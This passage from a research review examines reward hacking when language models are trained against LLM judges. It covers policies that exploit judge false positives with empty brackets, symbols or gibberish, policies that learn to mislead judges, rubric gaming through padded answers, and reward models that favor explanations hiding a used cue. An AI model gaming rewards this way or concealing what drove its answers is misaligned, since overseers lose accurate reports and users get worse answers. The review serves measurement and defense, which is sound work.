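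They then trained the policy in 36 runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of outputs that showed the pattern, were wrong and passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

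The false-positive rate was a better guide to whether a pattern would be exploited at all. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, exploited patterns had higher exposure than unexploited ones in 97% of comparisons, and a higher false-positive rate in 94%. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance. The 12 runs also started from only three versions of the policy, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent experiments would.

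Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. The starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so the bracket in the example should take over around step 85, with a likely range of 45 to 160. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the 36 runs.

### Tests where the two measures disagree

Lyu and colleagues tested this more directly in six further runs. They planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the patterns so that the policy wrote one more often while the judge accepted the other more often, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows three of the runs.

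| Judge | More frequent pattern | More readily accepted pattern | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.13% of outputs, 61% accepted, exposure 3.33 | 0.59% of outputs, 90% accepted, exposure 1.35 | More frequent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.46% of outputs, 69% accepted, exposure 4.33 | 0.66% of outputs, 86% accepted, exposure 1.46 | More frequent |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.87% of outputs, 30% accepted, exposure 1.43 | 1.40% of outputs, 90% accepted, exposure 3.23 | More readily accepted |

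The pattern with the higher exposure appeared first in all six runs, each time within the predicted range of steps but before its midpoint. Predictions based on false-positive rates alone would have been wrong in four of the runs, and those based on frequency alone would have been wrong in the other two.

In another four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, as a designer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of them. In two of the runs, the blocked pattern was the one the policy had exploited first in the original run. Blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, because the policy exploited a different pattern instead.

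### The more accurate of two related judges

Huang and colleagues had already found that improving a judge's accuracy can make it easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and tested it on answers that a rule-based checker had failed to match with the reference. Fine-tuning raised the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, from 68% to 73%, and its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepted, from 49% to 62%. They then used the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, without planting any patterns in it. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the same outputs fell. The policy was answering with a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish. Reward and ratings did not diverge in this way when the policy was trained against the original judge.

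In separate tests, the original judge also accepted about 24% of answers made of empty symbols. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit this. Lyu and colleagues compared the two judges under more equal conditions by training the same starting policies against both. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% compared with 93.3% for the original, but it accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, while the original did so on 13%.

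With difficult problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. The run in which it exploited the original judge was the only one where any pattern's exposure under that judge reached 1.92. The fine-tuned judge was better at recognizing correct answers in unfamiliar forms, which its accuracy score mainly measured, but worse at rejecting answers with no content.

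### Why exploitation required hard problems

All 12 cases of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both kinds of problems, so the difference came from the other responses in each group.

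For groups of eight and a reward of 1 or 0, GRPO gives an accepted response the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the group that the judge accepts. (The factor of 7/8 comes from dividing by the sample standard deviation.) If an empty answer is the only accepted response, $q$ is 1/8 and its advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, $q$ is 6/8 and the advantage drops to 0.54. Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. Each accepted empty answer therefore had about 2.6 times as much effect on hard problems.

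The judge also sometimes rejects the pattern, which lowers the pattern's average advantage. A bracket that passes 63% of the time has an average advantage of about +1 when the judge accepts 21% of all responses. When the judge accepts 64% of them, the bracket's average advantage is close to zero, because an ordinary attempt passes about as often. Lyu and colleagues tested a version of exposure that includes this comparison, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than the simple product did. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

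### The limits of planted patterns

These experiments show which pattern a policy finds when several are available. They give less evidence about how often a policy finds one in ordinary training. Before planting, 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03. In three control runs without planted patterns, the policy did not exploit the most easily fooled judge within 300 steps. The policy was small, the problems all had whole-number answers, and there was no KL penalty. Larger models may also find patterns outside these 14. The 7-billion-parameter policies of Zhao and Huang and their colleagues collapsed without planting, but no one has tested exposure in such a run.

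The shortcuts that entailment judges reward are often common before training. In the bracket example, about 1.3% of all responses are brackets that the judge accepts. Fully copied answers were more than ten times as common as that in Pham and colleagues' Qwen model before training, so copying did not have to be introduced deliberately.

The comparison is loose because accepting a copied sentence that the source supports is not a false positive in the usual sense. Lyu and colleagues' threshold of 1.92 and their finding about hard problems come from yes-or-no rewards in mathematics, so they may not apply to the graded support scores in earlier sections.

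### What to measure before training

An audit should report the judge's false-positive rate for each kind of bad output separately, because an average can hide a high rate for one kind. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected 13 of the 14 patterns almost every time but accepted a lone bracket on 85% of problems. Its average false-positive rate over all the patterns was only about 6%. The audit should also use the exact prompt, settings and answer extraction that training will use, since any of these can change the verdict.

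The second measurement is how often the starting policy produces each kind of output on the training questions. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses to measure this, about 5% as many as in one of their training runs. If a pattern appeared in none of them, its exposure was almost certainly no higher than 0.19. The designer also needs the judge's acceptance rate for ordinary responses, measured separately for easy and hard questions. Training makes a bad output more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the responses sampled alongside it.

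For an entailment judge, the list of patterns should include single copied sentences, statements too vague to be wrong, unjustified refusals, and invented names or job titles, like the ambassador in Roit and colleagues' summaries. Some of these are harder to count than a lone bracket, because a program can detect copying, but a person usually has to decide whether a refusal was justified or a name was missing from the source. The designer also has to decide which supported outputs the reward should exclude, since a false-positive rate based on support alone would count a copied sentence as a success.

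*Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring both kinds of judge error on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Nearly all the error rates in its survey come from fixed collections of text. In one exception, a judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That result comes from comparing different models, not from following one through training, but a judge may also miss more of a policy's wrong answers as the policy improves.

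### Why another pattern can take over later

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts only the first pattern the policy exploits. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy later exploited a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

In the table's Qwen2.5-7B run, for example, the judge initially accepted about 21% of all responses. It accepted 69% of responses with the frequent pattern, which had an average advantage of about 1.1. It accepted 86% of responses with the other pattern, which had an average advantage of about 1.5. But the frequent pattern was nearly four times as common, so it spread first and counted as exploited by step 40.

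As the frequent pattern filled more of each group, the group's acceptance rate rose toward 69%. The pattern was then being compared mainly with copies of itself, so its average advantage fell toward zero. The other pattern still had an advantage of about 0.3. It counted as exploited by step 50 and had replaced the frequent pattern by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 1.46.

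The second pattern can become dominant only if the policy still writes it by then. In the run in the table's first row, the policy had already stopped writing the pattern that the judge accepted more readily, so the first pattern remained dominant. Predicting whether another pattern will replace the dominant one therefore requires new samples from the partly trained policy, to see which patterns it still writes and whether the judge accepts any of them more often.

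## Whether a stronger judge or a detailed rubric solves the problem

A judge that makes fewer mistakes gives a policy less to exploit, so two obvious remedies for reward hacking are a stronger judge and a detailed rubric, which lists the specific criteria an answer should meet. Two teams tested these remedies in 2026 by training policies against one judge and evaluating them with others that were supposed to be better. The judges rated answers to general, medical and scientific questions without checking them against a source, but the results are also relevant to entailment rewards.

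### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Yale and Meta (2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer with judges that give a score immediately. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, whose scores they treated as correct, and had it rate about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The judges they compared were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to predict these ratings. Most of the reasoning judges were also trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning.

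Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts. The table shows five of the training judges. Agreement is measured before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' results under the gold judge |
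|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge | 89.3 | High scores |

Most policies trained with the non-reasoning judges came close to the maximum reward of 9, while their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four weights Liu and colleagues tried. Rubrics written by the gold judge for each prompt improved the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement by two points, but policies trained with that judge still hacked the reward.

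A judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict these outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, while the one with the lowest did not. The amount of reasoning mattered more. Judges that imitated very short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to worse hacking than those that averaged 200 tokens, and the best results came from judges that averaged almost 1,000. This reasoning takes a lot of computation, and running the judge took as many graphics processors as training the policy.

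### High scores for misleading answers

Policies trained against the two best reasoning judges kept improving by the gold judge's scores, slowly at first and much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to consistently mislead its judges instead of doing what users had asked. The gold judge's instructions already required a very low score for manipulative answers, and several attempts at stronger instructions failed.

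The answers also misled a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A similar policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, nearly matched o3 on the benchmark's hard prompts as well. The policies based on Qwen models scored lower.

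The reasoning judges therefore led to reward hacking that the gold judge couldn't detect, at least for the Llama policy. A likely reason is that a judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so the same answers mislead both. The non-reasoning judges probably had more weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, which is why it detected when policies exploited them. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that many models share some of these weaknesses.

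### A panel of three stronger judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave every question its own rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICML. A judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric for a question about the Harwick bridge might require the opening date, a mention of the trams and the year they stopped. Each verdict resembles an entailment judgment in which the answer is the premise and the criterion is the hypothesis.

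Such a reward can differ from an answer's real quality for two reasons. If $r$ is the reward, $r^*$ the score that a flawless judge would give with the same rubric, and $q$ the answer's quality on the same scale, then

$$r - q = (r - r^*) + (r^* - q)$$

The difference $r - r^*$ is judge error, and $r^* - q$ is rubric error. A better judge can reduce only judge error.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which took part in training, to estimate judge error separately from gaps in the rubric. They estimated judge error by comparing the training judge's verdicts with the panel's on the same rubric. To find what the rubric misses, they compared the panel's verdicts with and without it.

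The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on medical or science questions. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold judge. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The table also shows the medical policies' scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214 on HealthBench.

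| Measure | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
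| HealthBench, best score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| HealthBench, step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The divergence also appears in measures other than the share of rejected credits, which can rise simply because real improvements become rarer. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in rejected credits.

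The strong judge's reward stayed close to the panel's score throughout, perhaps partly because the runs ended before step 500. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, misleading answers became dominant much later than that, although a step is not the same amount of training in the two studies.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as mentioning the trams but not the year they stopped. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or did not fully explain. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

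A stronger judge need not be larger. *QUBRIC* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter judge trained policies about as well as a 235-billion-parameter judge or a commercial frontier model did. The paper's explanation is that how reliably a judge applies each criterion matters more than its general ability.

### What the rubric left out

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's rubric-based verdicts favored the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, were as follows.

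| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

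Answers that met more of these criteria also tended to contain more false claims, though not a larger proportion of them. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that they did not train with a rebalanced rubric to test the cause.

The judges who worked without the rubric still had instructions in their prompt to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions must explain some of their preference for the untrained model. On HealthBench questions, the same training lowered the overall rating by only 0.24 points.

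The stronger training judge reduced the damage. By GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall decline was 0.95 points in medicine, compared with 2.26 under the weak judge, and 0.31 in science, compared with 1.65. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have the policy write ten answers to each question, and measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls without the rubric. The drop shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. This signal tracked the panel's score closely in all four runs and stopped improving at about the same time. However, it compares the policy only with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong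 judge, the signal improved until the end of training.

Other teams change the rubric reward itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so the policy can't rely on the same ones every time. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, removing about half raised the average late-training score from a stronger judge by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. Scores still fell from their peak, by 16.4 points in science compared with 21.5 when no criteria were removed. The method also can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

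### Applying the distinction to entailment

An entailment reward can fail in the same two ways. Suppose three rewards use an error-free judge to score texts about the Harwick bridge. The only source is the newsletter, which gives the opening date as June 1931, but the reference answer is 1932.

| What the reward tests | Text | Flawless judge's verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source supports the summary | "Mayor Ellis opened the bridge in June 1931." | Rejected | The invented mayor earns nothing |
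| The note supports the reference answer | "A passage says the bridge opened in 1932." | Accepted | The invented evidence earns full marks |
| The source supports each sentence | "The bridge opened." | Accepted | The missing date costs nothing |

A weaker judge might accept the mention of the mayor, as Roit and colleagues' judge accepted the mention of an invented ambassador, so a better judge could make a real difference there.

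A stronger judge would not help with the other two texts, because the verdicts are already correct. To get the invented passage rejected, the designer has to give the judge the retrieved passages as a premise, which the reward in EviNote-RAG did not include. To penalize the missing date, the reward has to measure coverage as well as support. A stronger judge would not help with copied sentences either, since even a flawless one would accept them all.

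Rubric rewards and support rewards also have opposite effects on length. Rewarding answers for what they included made them longer and less accurate, while rewarding summaries for containing nothing unsupported made them shorter and less informative. Combining the two rewards, as Li, Wang and colleagues did with a checklist and a truthfulness score, could offset both effects. The designer would still have to decide how to weight the rewards and which facts to put on the checklist.

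### What agreement between judges shows

Disagreement between judges can be strong evidence of reward hacking. When Yang and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its scores from that judge rose to 72%, while its scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. A judge that was too strict by a constant amount would give lower scores throughout, but those scores would not fall while the answers were improving. The decline could still be misleading if Claude's errors changed with the policy's style, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers and found them more uniform and template-like than before.

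Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence, because they can both be right or share a weakness. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 all gave high scores to answers that misled them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced a similar result on purpose. They added a fixed bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer contained self-praise. The policy learned to praise its own answers, and its score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7. Training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares the answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored 10.5, slightly above the 10.3 before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the self-praise happened to match that judge's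 preferences.

Even very accurate judges from different companies can share most of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of comparisons, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula given earlier, their three votes are worth about 1.4 independent votes. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time, then when one makes a mistake, each of the others makes it too about 60% of the time.

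A low correlation doesn't prove that judges are reliable either. The same researchers reversed the correct labels on comparisons where a group of biased judges already favored the other answer. The majority became less accurate, but the ten judges appeared to be worth 6.0 independent votes, up from 3.4.

When Kohli asked nine judge models to reason step by step on entailment problems, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

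The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel probably share errors too. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. But against medical and science experts' labels on other answers, the members scored only 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria. Experts disagree with one another to a similar extent, so the panel's errors don't account for all of the difference.

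The strong training judge scored 80 on the same test, no worse than the panel. GPT-4o-mini scored 4 points lower than the strong judge in medicine and 6 points lower in science, but the gaps were 9 and 16 points when the judges were measured by agreement with the panel. The measures and the answers differ, but agreement with the panel may overstate how much better the strong judge is. The panel's score also means that its rejections may be wrong, even when all three members agree.

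### What human readers add

People also make mistakes, but their mistakes are less alike. Kohli estimated that the labels of ten human annotators on the same entailment problems were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 for the nine models. The estimate assumes that the annotators are interchangeable.

Human readers can also notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. Liu and colleagues discovered the misleading answers by reading them, after the gold judge and a public benchmark had both rated them highly. Finding a common problem this way takes little work. If it appears in 3% of a policy's answers, a random sample of 100 will include at least one example 95% of the time. Measuring a modest change in quality takes more reading. Pham and colleagues needed annotators to check 500 sentences to confirm a drop of about eight percentage points in errors.

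Human annotators sometimes confirm the judges' findings. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority vote of four language models favored a trained policy's answers in 63.3% of comparisons and the untrained model's in 13.3%. Human annotators, who didn't know which model wrote which answer, preferred the trained policy's in 50.7% and the untrained model's in 8.7%. The humans declared more ties, but when they picked a winner, they chose the trained policy about 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the language models. The test was small, and the annotators were not experts.

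Human labels can also show where judges err on the same examples, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using about 100 trusted examples for this purpose. For a training reward, some of these examples should come from the policy being trained.

Human evaluation can repeat a mistake in the reward's design if the raters answer the same question as the judge. Raters asked only whether an article supports a summary will approve one that leaves out the main fact. To detect the omission, they have to read the article and say what the summary should have included.

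## When the reasoning supports the answer but did not produce it

The last of the four links is that the reasoning produced the answer. Careful readers can find a missing fact, but neither they nor an entailment judge can tell from the text whether this link holds.

Suppose a user gives two models the newsletter and asks how many years trams ran across the Harwick bridge, adding that a professor thinks it was 27. Both models write, "The bridge opened in June 1931, and trams crossed it until 1958. 1958 − 1931 = 27. Answer: 27." Model A did the subtraction. Model B took 27 from the user's remark and then wrote an argument that led to it. An entailment judge gives both models full marks because the newsletter supports the argument and the argument supports the answer. It can't distinguish the models because their texts are identical. The difference appears only when the remark changes. If the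 user says the professor thinks it was 30, Model A still answers 27, but Model B answers 30.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) separates three properties of faithful reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the prompt adds nothing more that helps predict the answer, and necessary if changing the reasoning would change the answer. An entailment judge tests something close to sufficiency, and Model B's argument is sufficient but not necessary.

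Judges also make mistakes about the text itself. In *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers deleted steps from verified reasoning, and language models acting as judges consistently overrated how complete the remaining steps were. People have trouble too, and *State over Tokens* (2025) cites research in which human readers failed to identify the causal relations in how a model generated its reasoning.

### Removing, altering or replacing the reasoning

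Researchers test whether the reasoning produced the answer by changing the reasoning and having the model answer again. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several such tests.

| Test | What researchers do | Answer if the model uses its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut off the end of the reasoning | Changes |
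| Added mistake | Put an error into one step and have the model continue | Changes |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | Changes |
| Paraphrase | Reword the beginning and have the model continue | Stays the same |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget the content of one step | Changes |

In the tram example, a researcher could change 1931 to 1935 in the reasoning. A model that relies on its reasoning should answer 23, while Model B still answers 27. But a model that checks its reasoning against the newsletter might correct the year and also answer 27. The test would then wrongly count that model's reasoning as unused.

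Instead of waiting for the answer to change, researchers can measure how probable it was at each point in the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) as

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where $T$ is the length of the reasoning in tokens, $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after all of them. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer was already almost certain at the start, CIR is close to zero.

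They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and uninformative, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. The outcome reward does little on such tasks to train the model to use the reasoning it writes.

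### A reward for depending on the reasoning

A designer could make such a test part of the reward. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this in August with a model that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right only about 13% of the time. The model was Qwen3-8B, which can either reason first or decide directly. Its reward was

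$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{right decision}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\mathrm{dep})$$

where dep is 1 if cutting the reasoning off partway changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. A right decision therefore earns 1.3 if it depends on the rest of the reasoning and 1 if it doesn't.

This model behaves very differently when it doesn't reason. The untrained model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it decided directly, compared with 23.2% if it reasoned first. Interrupting the reasoning pushes it back toward speaking. A model that rightly stays silent can therefore earn the bonus because it needs some reasoning passage, whatever the passage contains. When all the responses in a group are right, only the bonus differs between them, so it alone determines the update.

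Mendi and Bent measured this effect with a control. Cutting the reasoning to its first half changed 27.7% of the untrained model's decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is their measure of how much the content of the reasoning matters. They trained three models with each reward, changing only the random seed.

| Reward | Gap in each run, in points | Average |
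|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 12.6 | |
| Right decisions only | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Right decisions and bonus | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 | 8.4 |

None of the six trained models depended on the content of its reasoning more than the untrained model did. The averages for the two rewards differ by 5.6 points, but the three runs with the accuracy reward alone span 18 points. The bonus may have limited the decline, since all three runs with it stayed positive, but three runs are too few to establish this. Neither reward measurably improved decisions.

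The training signal was also weak. In the standard setup, all eight responses got the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Mendi and Bent recommend that future rewards use a test with a filler control, which they have not yet tried in training.

### Rewards that made reasoning less informative

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues had more success when they added CIR to the outcome reward, which raised CIR and left accuracy about the same. They also rewarded sufficiency, measured by whether another language model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. This reward depends only on the text, as an entailment judge's score does, yet it generally raised CIR too. A text-based reward may therefore lead a model to use its reasoning, even though the text alone can't show whether it does.

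Those results rely mainly on the same measures that supplied the rewards. In *CRoS* (October 2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on puzzles with both of these rewards and several others, then applied a different test. They added hints to questions, selected the cases where a hint had changed the answer, and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Reward added to the outcome reward | Hint acknowledged | Sycophancy score | Accuracy on new puzzles |
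|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.2% | 0.106 | 37.0% |
| None | 18.8% | 0.139 | 41.8% |
| Early answering | 4.8% | 0.154 | 34.2% |
| CIR | 10.7% | 0.191 | 34.2% |
| Added mistake | 16.1% | 0.159 | 43.0% |
| Sufficiency | 13.3% | 0.106 | 43.8% |
| Scrambled order (CRoS) | 34.0% | 0.218 | 46.8% |

The early-answering and CIR rewards both truncate the reasoning, and they trained the model to write less. Its reasoning averaged 350 and 316 tokens, respectively, compared with 1,890 for the outcome reward alone, and the model explicitly derived its answer in fewer than a third of responses. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with uninformative reasoning has to guess, and a guess changes easily when part of the reasoning is removed. Under the added-mistake reward, a model that catches the inserted mistake keeps its answer and loses the reward. Self-correction fell from 18% of responses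 to 12% with this reward.

The CRoS reward shuffles the lines of the reasoning without removing any. It measures how much the shuffling lowers the log-probability of the original answer, and correct answers with larger drops earn more. The model trained with it kept its reasoning long and acknowledged hints more often. However, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the score, so the reward doesn't directly test whether the model in training needs the steps in order, only whether the copy does.

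The higher rate of acknowledgment came with more sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's suggestion. If the sycophancy score is the share of answers that changed to match a hint, roughly 14% of the CRoS model's answers followed a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 11% after ordinary outcome training and 8% before training. The model also became less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

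### Training on one measure of faithfulness at a time

Sun and colleagues asked whether reasoning that becomes more faithful by one test also becomes more faithful by the others. They had three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write 40 pieces of reasoning for each multiple-choice question, scored them with one test, and used the best and worst as a pair for DPO. The three models, five tests and two sets of questions made 30 configurations.

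DPO improved the targeted score in 29 of the 30, and supervised training on the best reasoning alone improved it in 26. These tests can therefore provide a usable training signal, although each result was measured with the same test used to choose the training examples.

Gains on the other tests were less reliable. Across both training methods, training on one of the four tests that change the written reasoning improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases. For example, training Llama-3.1-8B on the added-mistake test nearly doubled its score there, from 0.097 to 0.191, but its early-answering score barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.119, and its paraphrase score got worse.

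The added-mistake and paraphrase tests may conflict, because models score well on the first if their answers change when the reasoning changes, and on the second if their answers stay the same when the reasoning is reworded. In 8 of 12 cases, training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrase score, which a designer who reported only the added-mistake score would miss.

Training on the unlearning test improved the other scores more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases, though Sun and colleagues left out one configuration in which most scores fell. But the test takes about 20 minutes per response on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering. Scoring the 512 responses of a single reinforcement learning step would take that processor about a week, so Sun and colleagues scored all the reasoning before training began.

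They also note that no test is known to measure faithfulness correctly, because nobody has a record of the model's actual reasoning to compare with its stated reasoning.

### Reward models that favor concealment

Preference training can reward models for explanations that omit what influenced their answers. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) demonstrates this in two settings. In Math Book, the prompt includes the solution to the problem and an instruction not to use it. In BiasQA, the model chooses "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentions someone's profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

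The reward model receives only the prompt and the response. It gave high scores to right answers that never mentioned the solution and lower scores to right answers that acknowledged using it. A model that copies the solution therefore scores higher if it doesn't disclose the copying.

Without training the model, Ferreira and colleagues first sampled 16 responses per problem from Llama-3.1-8B and kept the one with the highest reward. On Math Book, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that disclosed using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

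They then gave the reward model information about whether the cue had affected the answer. For each prompt, they made a second version without the cue, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". If the model's answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used the cue. The reward model could then penalize the use of a cue even when the original response did not mention it.

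They tried two rules for adding the admission. The broad rule adds it whenever the two answers differ. The narrow rule adds it only when the answer matched the cue in the original version but not in the other. The table shows the share of questions with an unfaithful explanation. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gave the right or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present, and the explanation didn't mention the cue. The figures use the majority answer from 16 samples and the larger of two reward models.

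| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| DPO, broad rule | 35.2% | 7.5% |
| DPO, narrow rule | 32.5% | 11.7% |

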